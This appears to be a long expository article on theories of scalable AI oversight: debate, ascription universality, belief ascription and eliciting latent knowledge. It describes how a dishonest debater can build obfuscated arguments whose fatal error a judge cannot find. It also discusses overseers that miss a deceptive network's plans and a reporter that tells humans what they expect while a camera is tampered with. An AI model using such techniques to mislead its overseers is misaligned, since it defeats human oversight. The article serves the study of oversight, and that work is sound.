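Debate is another candidate for the overseer, and it can reduce the amount of checking. An argument in which every claim splits in two, through 30 levels, ends in about a billion small claims. A tree would have to check all of them, but two debaters who disagree can choose a path down to a single claim, and the judge only has to check that one. *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, proves that for problems in roughly the class PSPACE, the number of bits the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length.

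The theorem covers only the judge's work. The debaters still have to know which path leads to the mistake, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that they often don't. In tests with human debaters and judges, partly on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

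Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048. Quick tests show that the number isn't prime, but finding its two factors is far harder. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that it is prime, chooses some number X, and argues that no factor is smaller than X and none is larger. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without knowing something about the factors, and with enough rounds would have to find one. They don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust such arguments. The physics arguments worried them more, because those arguments looked much like honest ones.

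In their method for constructing such an argument, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would support the wrong answer and is probably true if that answer is right, but about 50% likely to be true if it's wrong. The debater then argues for the subclaim in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

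A judge who checks steps at random has little chance of finding a single error in a long argument. If an argument has a million steps and one is wrong, checking a thousand of them finds the error 0.1% of the time. An honest argument of the same length would look almost the same to the judge, who would find no errors in it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check in this way, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They had hoped to verify far larger arguments, and believed that the problem limits amplification as well as debate.

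A physicist may be justifiably confident in a conclusion about an iceberg because of concepts and instincts built up over years. An argument that a layperson could follow may have a completely different structure, so the physicist's instincts don't help to find an error in it. Similarly, a trained network could "know" that a conclusion is false, in the sense that matters for ascription universality, and still be unable to help a judge see why.

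### Debate with probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to locate the error. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability looks wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. Human judgment settles the last round. The prover gains by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

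Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can only guess, and will usually pick a true one, for which the estimator is off by just 0.1. If the prover does the same thing in the next round, the error is at most about 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing from a flaw that it can't find either.

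The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest prover with a suitable way of breaking up the problem can secure a minimum expected payoff, whatever the estimator does. Second, if a prover often answers wrongly, some estimator can keep that prover's average payoff below this minimum, using a bounded multiple of the prover's computing power.

A way of breaking up the problem is suitable if the prover can answer all the subclaims correctly and the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with ten essential steps, any one error ruins the conclusion, so ρ is 10.

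The difference grows with depth. Training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of levels. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4 and 100,000 if it is 10. If each claim has ten subclaims, the bottom level has 100,000 claims, so when ρ is 10, debate saves nothing over visiting all of them.

If an honest prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe way to fail, since the estimator can still beat a dishonest prover without stability. They suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The guarantee holds only on average, so a judge may still reach the wrong verdict on a particular question. Three of the authors found and fixed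 an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

The estimator may also need a lot of compute. The bound on its size contains the factor 2^{3q}, where q is the number of subclaims at each level, and for ten subclaims that factor alone is about a billion. The proof shows that a small enough estimator exists, but nobody could run the procedure it uses to construct one, because that procedure needs the true answers at every step. Training would have to find the estimator instead.

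These theorems treat human judgment as an oracle, which answers questions but can't be inspected. Some of the strongest results about checking long computations involve only one prover, but they work by rewriting the problem in terms of polynomials, and nobody knows how to do that for a person's judgment. Using two competing debaters avoids this difficulty because the judge can put the final question to a person without rewriting it.

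*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends single-prover proofs to computations that consult an oracle. According to the paper, this works if the oracle is a simple enough polynomial, or if the computation is robust, meaning a small fraction of wrong oracle answers wouldn't change the result. Like stability, robustness rules out arguments that one bad step can overturn. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a different debate protocol, with guarantees for the worst case rather than the average case.

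For the payment network, a prover could argue that payments from a new phone on the day of a password change usually come from stolen accounts, and point to hundreds of past cases. People could check those cases, and no single one would matter much, so the argument would be stable. But the prover first has to know that h1 stands for this combination of signs and be able to put that into words. The theorem assumes the prover can already answer all the subclaims, so it doesn't cover the search for a bridging hypothesis.

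*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes a related criticism of the wider field. Theories of oversight generally assume that a correct answer comes with a way to certify it, as a solved puzzle does, and the paper argues that they should center on learning instead. When a network has learned a regularity from millions of examples, there may be nothing to certify its answer except those examples and the network's track record.

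## Can "what a computation knows" be defined?

How much the tree has to work out depends on what an observer may say the network knows. Christiano counts every reasonable ascription, and admits in *Towards formalizing universality* that "reasonable" is the least formal part of his definition. His rough test is whether the hard reasoning happens in the network rather than in the ascription.

A program that copies its input shows why he needs a test. Given RSA-2048, it returns the same number. An observer could then divide the output by 2, 3, 4 and so on, and say the program believes that the first number to divide it evenly is a factor. This rule fits on one line and never gives a wrong answer, so a judge would trust the belief. If the rule is reasonable, the copying program knows the factors of RSA-2048, and an overseer with slightly more computing power would have to know them too, but no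 such overseer could.

Crediting a program with every consequence of what it knows leads to the same trouble. A program that stored the axioms of arithmetic would then know every theorem that follows from them.

### Rocks and walls

Philosophers ran into this problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument and replies to it.

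A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state comes next. Putnam's example switches back and forth between two states, A and B. He compares it with an object such as a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. He assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because signals from outside keep disturbing it. He labels its states in the seven successive minutes s1 to s7, then defines A as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B as "s2, s4 or s6". Under these definitions, the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any other automaton that takes no input. Searle similarly claimed that one could interpret his wall as running the word processor WordStar.

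Chalmers replies that one matching sequence isn't enough. To run the program, the rock would have to go from A to B reliably, even if conditions around it had been different. It would also have to behave correctly in states that never came up during those seven minutes. But he finds that an object can easily meet this stricter condition for automata without inputs, since it only needs a reliable clock and a dial, meaning a part that stays where it is set. He concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

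Adding inputs doesn't entirely solve the problem. Chalmers compares an idle machine, which outputs 0 whatever number it receives, with a prime tester, which works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 anyway. If the idle machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it counts as running the prime tester's program under some mapping. An observer who accepted that mapping would say the idle machine secretly knows which numbers are prime. Christiano can't exclude this case by ignoring knowledge that never affects the output, because he wants the overseer to find hidden knowledge.

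Chalmers's solution is to describe a machine's state as a list of separate parts, each in its own place, and to require the right result for every combination of the parts' values. In the bank's payment network, the parts would include h1 and h2. None of the 300 held payments had both at 1, but anything that runs the network must still give the right output for that combination.

An object could still qualify trivially if each part kept a record of all the others. With three parts, these records triple in size at every step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. No real object could do this, but Chalmers thinks even a merely possible one shouldn't count. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each change of state, but leaves the details open. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker version of Putnam's claim, in which every open system,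 over a limited time, goes through the same sequence of states as a program does on one run.

If we settled this dispute, we would know which program an object runs, but not what the program's states mean. Chalmers's condition can establish that a system computes h1 from x1 and x2 without establishing that h1 stands for a stolen account. An observer has to supply that translation, and the translation could still perform the difficult part of the computation.

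### Limiting the translation

One way to prevent this is to limit how complex a translation can be. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* points out that even the list 1, 2, 3 and so on "implements" any program if someone matches each number to one of the program's steps. Such a mapping only lists the steps. The post contrasts this mapping with reductions in complexity theory, which translate one problem into another. Computer scientists limit the work a reduction can do, because otherwise it could solve the problem itself.

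Limiting the translation's length would exclude the wrong things. Putnam's mapping is long because it needs an entry for each moment, but the rule that finds factors is one line. Long lists of answers are mostly harmless anyway, because the judge has no reason to believe an answer that someone wrote in.

A limit on running time works better. The factor rule would take far longer than copying the number, so the limit would exclude it. A sensible limit might be the number of steps C takes. Christiano already treats a selection process as part of C, and the observer's translation could be treated the same way. If C takes n steps and the translation takes at most n more, the overseer's budget only has to double. Translating h1 into "stolen account" takes a single step, so it falls within this limit.

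But the observer could also write the answer into the rule: "Whatever this program outputs, it believes that p divides RSA-2048." This rule takes almost no time to run. Christiano holds that arbitrary fixed beliefs don't make the overseer's job any harder, but if p happens to be a factor, a judge who hears this belief can confirm it by division. So fixed beliefs are harmless only if hearing them doesn't let the judge confirm them.

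Counting the work of finding the rule, as well as the work of running it, would exclude this case but weaken the standard where it matters most. Finding out what a large network's hidden values mean may take an enormous amount of work, and the overseer would then not have to know whatever was hardest to find, including a deceptive network's plans.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a result for neural networks that resembles Putnam's. Researchers sometimes say that a network implements an algorithm because they have found a map between the network's hidden values and the algorithm's intermediate results. To test the map, they run the network on two inputs. They use the map to locate one intermediate result, copy it from one run into the other, and let the network finish. The map passes if the network's output matches what the algorithm would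 produce after the same swap.

Sutter and colleagues showed that a map of unlimited complexity can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it. Their proof assumes, among other things, that every layer keeps all the information about the input. In effect, the map can then recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and pick hidden values that lead to the right output.

They also trained such maps. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango, and has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The maps scored almost perfectly on models with random weights, which can't do the task. But the maps did badly on names that weren't in the training data, so part of what they had learned was specific to the training names.

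Linear maps, which can only add up weighted hidden values, followed a network's real ability much more closely as it trained. But allowing only linear maps could miss some of what a network stores, because there is evidence that networks store some information in other ways. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

Random networks at least provide a useful comparison. If an observer can use a map to find an algorithm in random weights, most of that algorithm must come from the map. The observer could therefore credit a trained network only with what a map reveals in it but not in a random network. This would be a practical version of Christiano's test, although the result would still depend on which maps the observer tried.

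### Beliefs and goals

A commenter on Christiano's post said that it is impossible in general to deduce a program's preferences from its outputs, even with a bias towards simple explanations, and that beliefs have the same problem. The commenter claimed the result about preferences as their own work, so they were presumably one of the two researchers who had published it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent using two components. A reward function R gives the value the agent places on each action in each situation. A planner p turns R into a policy π, which is what the agent actually does:

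p(R) = π

Even if an observer knows π perfectly, every possible R fits it, because some planner ignores R and produces π regardless. Simplicity doesn't narrow this down. Given a description of a chess program's moves, each of these explanations adds very little to it:

- The program wants nothing and simply makes these moves.
- It wants to make exactly these moves, and does what it wants.
- It wants to avoid exactly these moves, and always does what it wants least.

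The explanation of a person's behavior that most of us would accept is probably longer, because it has to describe many biases in detail. Any explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the agent has the reverse preferences and acts against them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply them.

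The same trade-off applies to beliefs. If a chess program sacrifices its queen, it might want to win and believe that the sacrifice works, or want to lose and believe that the sacrifice fails.

An observer can infer an agent's beliefs much better if the agent's goal is known. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, gives the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments and wants as many patients as possible to recover. If the agent chooses treatment B when A cures 60% of patients, but chooses A when A cures 70%, it must believe that B cures between 60% and 70%. The introduction also presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep succeeding when the mechanisms around them change. If such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices reveal its whole model of the causes that affect its goal.

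Real agents don't choose perfectly, and an observer can't test them in every situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that a world model guides an agent's actions. They derive bounds on what an observer can predict about the agent in a new environment from its past behavior alone.

Christiano doesn't need to know the agent's goal. He said in the comments that he wasn't assuming there is a fact about what a system believes, so he never has to choose between ascriptions.

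This handles reversed explanations well. Suppose an observer reads the payment network backwards and says that it gives theft a probability of 0.1 when h1 is 1 and 1 when h1 is 0. A judge who learns that the ascribed belief is near 0.1 can still tell that h1 is 1, and so expects theft with probability 0.9. The backwards reading carries the same information about theft as the correct one, so it makes the overseer's job no harder. The same mistake would be serious for someone who wanted to satisfy an agent's preferences, because acting on a reversed reward function would mean doing what the agent least wants.

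So the result about preferences doesn't defeat Christiano's definition, but he still needs assumptions like those Armstrong and Mindermann describe to decide which ascriptions are reasonable. If he allows too many, the copying program counts as knowing the factors of RSA-2048, and every overseer fails. An overseer can also pass when he allows too few, even though the network knows something important that the allowed ascriptions leave out.

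### Small programs

The commenter who asked about a program that adds two numbers also pointed out that Christiano's examples were all fairly opaque. When people can't see how a program works, they naturally explain its behavior as if it had beliefs and goals, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance. The commenter wanted to know about programs that anyone can understand, such as one that converts GIF images to JPEG.

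An observer could say that the converter believes JPEG is the better format, but this is a fixed belief and so a harmless one.

The converter is a harder case if an observer uses an image classifier as the translation and says that the converter believes there is a dog in the picture. This is unreasonable by Christiano's test, because the classifier is what recognizes the dog. But a small classifier can be fast, so a limit based on the converter's running time might allow this translation.

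The commenter's last example was a theorem prover that searches for proofs at random. When it finds a proof, a tree of people can check the proof and so know what the program knows. Its failures also carry information. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a conjecture has a short proof, and a search of this length would find such a proof half the time. If the search fails, the chance that a short proof exists drops to a third:

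0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3

An observer can reasonably ascribe this belief to the program, even though nothing inside it represents a probability. The overseer therefore has to consider how long the program has searched, as well as what it has found.

Christiano's idea is to judge what a program knows by what its output depends on. For an ordinary fact, an observer can test this by changing the fact and running the program again. For example, switching x1 from 1 to 0 shows whether the payment network's decision depends on the new phone. This test fails for Christiano's example of a prime number, because in standard logic a false mathematical premise implies everything. "If 337 were composite, the program would return 0" is true, and so is "If 337 were composite, the program would return 1." Such statements are called logical counterfactuals, and there is no accepted definition that makes one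 true and the other false.

Observers can try other numbers instead. One program takes an odd number n and returns 1 if dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves a remainder of 1. For every odd number from 3 to 339, it returns 1 exactly when the number is prime. But it also returns 1 for 341, which is not prime because it equals 11 × 31. Below 1,000, it returns 1 for 170 odd numbers, and 167 of them are prime.

If an observer only tests numbers up to 339, the program seems to know that 337 is prime. If the observer tests up to 1,000, the program seems only about 98% sure. Nothing about the program makes either range the right one. Christiano can allow both ascriptions, and an overseer that can check 337 for itself will dominate both. Dominance is harder when the overseer can't check the fact, because its answer then has to hold up against every range an observer might reasonably choose.

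### Leaving out the word "belief"

The writer of the 2021 parable about blue skin tried to rewrite Christiano's definition without the word "belief", which he was using for several different things. His version replaces a computation's beliefs with κ, a list of "action-shaping intelligible information". Roughly, these are the facts that lead the computation to act as it does, and each can be stated in a sentence, such as "The sky is blue." The computation takes in the state of the world, which includes κ, and produces a list of actions.

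Without a further condition, κ could contain almost anything. Adding "Paris is in France" to κ, for example, wouldn't change the payment network's decision to hold a payment. The author therefore requires a causal connection between the facts and the actions, but doesn't provide the theory of causation this needs.

Suppose the payment network holds a payment because h1 is 1. The new phone and the changed password clearly belong in κ. If a thief took over the account, the theft led to both, so perhaps it belongs in κ too. But the network would also hold the payment if an honest customer had bought a phone and changed the password on the same day. We would need a theory of causation to decide whether the network is responding to theft or only to the new phone and changed password.

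Restricting κ to information that shapes actions may also exclude too much. The tampered payment network still computes h1, but h1 no longer affects the output. Christiano's definition still lets an observer say that this part of the network detects the theft, while the rewritten definition leaves the theft out of κ because it no longer shapes anything the network does. An overseer could therefore meet the rewritten definition without knowing about h1, the only number in the network that the bank could use to discover the theft.

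## Can "better informed" be defined?

Universality needs a criterion for when an overseer is better informed than a network, even if everyone agrees on which beliefs an observer may ascribe to the network. Christiano's formula uses a judge, who must expect the overseer to be right on average whatever the judge learns about the overseer and the network. This requires both that the overseer has absorbed everything useful in the network's beliefs and that the judge trusts the overseer. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano says that he originally wanted only the first requirement. He considers including the second a small defect, because universality implies it anyway.

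### Facts that only the judge knows

A commenter on the post found that an overseer can fail the second requirement even if the computation it oversees knows nothing. Suppose the judge thinks of a random number from 0 to 10, and it happens to be 7. The overseer's best estimate is 5, but the judge expects 7, so the two sides of the formula differ and the overseer fails.

The commenter suggested a different equation:

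𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

On the left, the judge has heard only what the overseer expects X to be, while on the right it has also heard something else about the two sets of beliefs. The overseer passes if the extra information makes no difference. For the random number, both sides are 7, so the overseer passes.

Christiano replied that this doesn't get rid of the problem. Let Y be 0 or 1, and suppose only the judge knows which. Let Z[0] and Z[1] be two quantities that the overseer and the computation know but the judge doesn't. Let X = Z[Y], so that Y determines which of the two quantities X equals.

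Suppose Y is 1, Z[0] is 0 and Z[1] is 1, which makes X equal to 1. The overseer thinks Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it expects X to be the average of the two Zs. The judge knows that X is Z[1], but considers these four cases equally likely:

| Z[0], Z[1] | X | Overseer expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The overseer's estimate of X is 0.5. A judge who hears only this is left with the two middle rows and expects X to be 0.5. If the judge also hears that the overseer expects Z[1] to be about 1, only the second row is left, and the judge expects X to be 1. The overseer fails the amended test, although the computation has no information that the overseer lacks.

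An overseer that always answers backwards also passes under the amendment, though it should fail. It gives theft a probability of 0 when it is certain of a theft and 1 when it is certain there was none. A judge who knows this can decode the answers, and nothing else the judge hears will then change the judge's conclusion. Reading a network's beliefs backwards does no harm, but an overseer that answers backwards would reward the wrong actions.

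Another possible repair is to let the judge hear all of the overseer's stated beliefs first, and then ask whether the network's beliefs add anything. This works for the example with Y and Z, because the judge would already have heard about both Zs. But a payment tree that only reports the hidden values would also pass, because a judge who knows what those values imply about theft has nothing more to learn from the network's belief.

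### Whose point of view?

An overseer can be universal for one person and not for another, because it has to know what the person assessing it knows. Christiano says a debate he judges may be universal from his point of view, but one that Alice judges can't be unless he believes she knows everything he knows. If he has read about a new kind of fraud and she hasn't, he will expect her debates to miss it.

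He doesn't think this is necessarily a big problem. Google's engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users well, and users with different beliefs might disagree, as they might about any other product.

It is a bigger problem for trees in which each person sees only a few words at a time, because that limit keeps people from using skills that require seeing a lot of material at once. An accountant who can spot a forged invoice by leafing through a whole folder may not be able to do it ten words at a time. Most judges have skills like this, so the tree can't be universal from their point of view. Someone would have to evaluate the tree from an equally limited point of view and then argue that this was good enough. Christiano worried that such an argument might be circular.

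A commenter thought it was sensible to distrust a point of view more limited than one's own by default, and said Christiano had given no reason to do otherwise. Christiano replied with the example of someone convincing you that, if you didn't know much chemistry, you would expect an AI to turn out well. He thought you should be pretty happy with that. The AI might still cause a chemical disaster that you could have predicted, but he thought that overall you should not expect a safety problem.

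The example suggests that the standard protects better against plots than against accidents. If the AI used its knowledge of chemistry to plan a poisoning, a judge who knew no chemistry could often tell from the AI's record that its beliefs about chemicals were reliable. To meet the standard, the overseer would then have to know what the AI knew. But an AI that knows no more chemistry than the judge can still mix the wrong chemicals by accident, and an overseer could meet the standard without foreseeing the accident.

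Christiano didn't want to rely on limited points of view for long. He said he needed them because of a deficiency in his definition. He still thought any actual proof would probably have to use a limited point of view, because nobody could write everything they know into a proof. He hoped for a definition without a judge, probably based on justified belief. Philosophers had long worked on very similar problems, but he didn't think they had made enough progress for his purposes.

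### Is it enough not to expect trouble?

The judge can trust an overseer that is in fact worse informed than the computation. Christiano accepts this because he thinks no overseer could guarantee more. He argues that people work on AI safety because they are concerned that something bad will happen, so a technique that removes the grounds for this concern has dealt with the original problem. He adds that they should still look for other reasons to worry.

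One commenter asked whether "expect" meant a probability above one half. Christiano said he meant something much stronger than any fixed probability. Suppose the overseer puts the chance of a break-in at 1%, and the judge then learns that the agent is plotting something the overseer can't identify. If the overseer dominates the agent, the judge's estimate stays at 1%, because the judge doesn't think the agent is any better than the overseer at finding attacks that work.

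If someone tries a thousand agents, each with an independent 1% chance of getting past the overseer by luck, about ten will succeed. Christiano's remedy is to treat the whole search as the computation, but then an overseer that needed k times the compute of one agent needs k times the compute of all thousand.

Another reader at first took Christiano to be saying that a risk doesn't matter as long as people can't see it, even if they would see it if they were smarter or more thorough. Hubinger pointed out that the judge has to keep trusting the overseer given any finite amount of information about what the overseer and the computation believe. This requirement rules out much more than the risks people can see today. The reader then took it to mean that no research would ever turn up convincing evidence of a risk.

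That goes too far, because Φ covers only the beliefs of the two systems. A technician who opens a computer and finds a chip that shouldn't be there has learned something about the computer. The judge could then reasonably stop trusting an overseer that had called the design safe.

### Questions about the overseer's own answer

The formula also has a problem when the overseer's answer affects what happens. Suppose the question is whether a thief will get the money from a certain payment, and the bank blocks the payment if the overseer puts the chance at 50% or more. If the overseer says 30%, the thief gets the money, and if it says 70%, the thief gets nothing. Every answer is wrong, so no overseer can pass the test for this question if the judge knows the bank's policy.

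Requiring Φ to be open doesn't solve this. "The overseer's answer is below 50%" is an open property. Given that property, the judge is certain the thief will get the money, so the left side of the formula is 1 while the right side is below 0.5.

X needs a restriction too. Christiano says that avoiding such paradoxes requires at least that X be continuous, meaning that a small change in the beliefs changes X only slightly. Suppose the bank instead blocks payments at random, with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the overseer's answer goes from 49% to 51%. Now 50% is a correct answer, because the bank blocks half of the payments that get it. But an overseer that said 50.5% would be off by about 25 percentage points, because the bank would block three quarters of those payments. Continuity ensures that a correct answer exists, but giving it can still be very hard.

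One commentator thought Christiano must have meant that Φ itself should be continuous, and took this to mean that Φ depends on only finitely many expectations. The claim about finiteness is nearly right, since finitely many expectations are always enough to confirm an open property, but which ones are needed can vary from case to case.

But continuity is too strict for a property that is either true or false. The set of beliefs it is true of and the set it is false of would both have to be open, and a continuous range can't be split into two open pieces. For example, "above 0.9" is open, but "0.9 or below" isn't. The only continuous properties would be true of all possible beliefs or of none, so learning one would tell the judge nothing.

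Replacing yes and no with a weight between 0 and 1 avoids this. For instance, the weight could rise from 0 to 1 as the overseer's answer goes from 0.89 to 0.91. The test would then compare weighted averages of X and of the overseer's answers.

### Stating everything it knows

In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger requires only that a system's stated beliefs contain as much information as any other beliefs an observer could ascribe to it. Irving called this version belief closure.

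A forum post, *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?*, objects that a streetlight with a light sensor would satisfy Hubinger's definition but be useless as an overseer. If the light is on, one can say the streetlight believes it is dark outside, and there is nothing more to ascribe to it. The post's best guess is that the definition describes a computation that is easy to oversee.

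The two definitions are closer than the streetlight suggests. The streetlight passes only because it computes almost nothing. By contrast, a tree that emulates a network contains the network's computation, so an observer can ascribe the network's beliefs to that part of the tree. If the tree also states everything that anyone could reasonably ascribe to it, its statements include all of the network's beliefs.

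Christiano thought this approach was probably better in the long run. He expected the right definition to work both for scoring an agent's actions and for keeping HCH's own reasoning safe. But Hubinger's version is still relative to what we currently know, so it needs a judge, and it leaves "as much information" undefined.

### Comparing evidence

The statistician David Blackwell defined "better informed" in the early 1950s, in work that Dorst and colleagues cite. One source of evidence is at least as informative as another if everyone could make decisions at least as well with it, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever was at stake. Blackwell showed that this is true exactly when adding noise to the first source can reproduce the second.

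For example, suppose a fraud test gives the right result 90% of the time, whether or not there was a fraud. If a clerk reverses 20% of the results at random, the share of right results falls to

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Another test that is right 74% of the time is therefore no more useful to anyone than the clerk's altered results, and nobody has a reason to prefer it to the original test.

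Blackwell's ordering holds for every set of starting beliefs, so it doesn't depend on the choice of judge. It also handles the example of Y and Z, where the overseer and the computation are equally informed because they have the same evidence.

But it compares evidence and assumes that anyone who has it draws every conclusion that follows. Anyone with the payment network's inputs and weights can work out h1, so a tree that has them counts as at least as well informed as the network. Similarly, RSA-2048 counts as being as informative as its two factors, because they follow from it. Christiano avoided comparing evidence because he is interested in agents that draw different conclusions from the same data.

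### Deferring to an expert

Dorst and colleagues compare beliefs, so their approach can distinguish between people who have drawn different conclusions from the same evidence. They propose that you defer to an expert if you would rather make any decision using the expert's opinions than your own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. In Christiano's notation, with the judge deferring to the overseer, it says that for every quantity X and every threshold t,

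𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X] ≥ t] ≥ t

If the judge learns that the overseer's expected value of X is at least t, the judge's expected value of X is also at least t. Applying the same rule to −X gives the matching condition for low estimates.

Christiano's formula implies this, since Φ can be the statement that the overseer's estimate is above a threshold. But his formula is stricter. Suppose a judge thinks a payment is equally likely to come from a thief or the account's owner, and knows that the overseer will give theft a probability of 0.9 if it was the thief and 0.2 if it was the owner. The judge becomes certain of theft on hearing 0.9, so the two sides of Christiano's formula are 1 and 0.9, and the overseer fails. But the overseer's estimate is closer to the truth than the judge's original 0.5 in both cases, so the judge would be happy to let the overseer decide whether to block the payment.

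This overseer is "modest" in Dorst and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't take into account that its own answer settles the question. A very large tree could easily be modest in this way, since nobody in it knows what answer the whole tree will produce.

An overseer that knows exactly what it thinks can also earn trust without matching the judge's estimates. *Local Trust*, a post based on the same work, describes a weather forecaster who is always right when she is certain of rain, but when she says 75%, the chance is only 70%. It rains on 75% of all the days when she says at least 75%. For every bet on rain, you would still rather use her forecasts than your own estimate of 40%, even though you would lower her 75% to 70% if you heard it.

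The weaker condition is nearly enough for scoring an agent's actions. Let X again be U(a₁) − U(a₂), the difference in value between two actions, and let t be 0. If the overseer rates a₁ at least as highly as a₂, a judge who totally trusts the overseer will expect a₁ to be at least as good. But the agent's choice may reveal something about the agent's beliefs, so the judge must still trust the overseer after learning this.

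Total Trust leaves out the agent's beliefs. The blind payment tree passes Total Trust on the question of theft because its answer of 0.3 is right on average. A natural extension is to ask whether the judge would rather leave a decision to the network than to the overseer. Suppose the bank gains 1 for every call that catches a theft and loses 1 for every call to an honest customer. If the bank uses the tree's 0.3, each call is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so it calls nobody. If it uses the belief ascribed to the network, it calls the 100 customers with h1 = 1 and gains 90 − 10 = 80. The judge would choose the network, so the tree fails the extended test.

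This comparison is also fair to the overseer that doesn't know Y. That overseer has the same beliefs as the computation, so they would make the same decisions, and the judge has no reason to prefer the computation. An overseer that answers backwards would fail.

Testing the overseer only on yes-or-no questions wouldn't be enough. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possibilities, which the judge considers 17%, 56% and 27% likely. The judge trusts the expert's probability for every yes-or-no question, including conditional ones. A bet pays 29 in the first case, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The expert will want to take this bet no matter which probabilities the expert turns out to have, but the judge expects to lose 0.26 on it.

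They also show that you have Total Trust in an expert exactly when you expect the expert to be at least as accurate as you are, under every scoring rule in a broad class. These are the rules under which everyone expects their own estimate to score best. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) proves a version of this result for scores that assess estimates of all quantities together.

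Both works assume that everyone's expectations are coherent, but a tree of people might not have coherent expectations. For example, it might give a probability of 0.6 to a theft and 0.6 to no theft. The theorem about decisions also covers only finitely many possibilities, whereas Christiano treats beliefs as infinite tables.

The judge's private knowledge is also still a problem. A judge who is thinking of the number 7 wouldn't defer to an overseer that expects the number to be 5. The judge could defer only on certain questions, as people do with a weather forecaster, but someone would have to choose those questions in advance. If a bank trusted its overseer about new phones and changed passwords but left empty form fields off the list, it would have no assurance about a fraud that showed up only in empty fields.

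## Has the criterion, or a weaker form of it, been proved or tested?

No one has proved the conjecture that HCH, debate or any other overseer is ascription universal. The theorems about debate assume that one side can already answer the questions it raises, so they leave out the hardest part of Christiano's standard. Christiano and his colleagues have since turned to narrower problems that they can state without defining belief. Other researchers have tested ways to get a fact out of a model that withholds it.

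### Getting a model to report what it knows

Christiano now directs the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *ARC's first technical report* (2021) announced the Center's work on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to tell people what it has worked out internally. The announcement describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

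ARC's standard example is a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. One model, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal values and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on simple cases, where they can tell what happened and supply the right answer.

Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and reports what that part indicates. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted video and reports that conclusion. *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains the human simulator using Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how facts influence one another. The human simulator translates only the observations into the human's diagram,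 then fills in the rest by reasoning as the human would.

The two reporters disagree when a thief tampers with the camera:

| What happened | Predicted video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the diamond | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
| A thief took it in plain view | Empty stand | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief took it and hacked the camera | Diamond | Stolen | Safe |

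People can give the right answer only for the first two rows, so training doesn't favor either reporter. More examples of the same kind won't help. A process that outputs true statements only when someone can check them poses the same difficulty.

A tree of people that blindly emulates the predictor is in the same position as the human simulator. The tree computes the predicted video, and the person at the top looks at it and sees a diamond. Everything the predictor worked out about the thief passed through the tree only as numbers.

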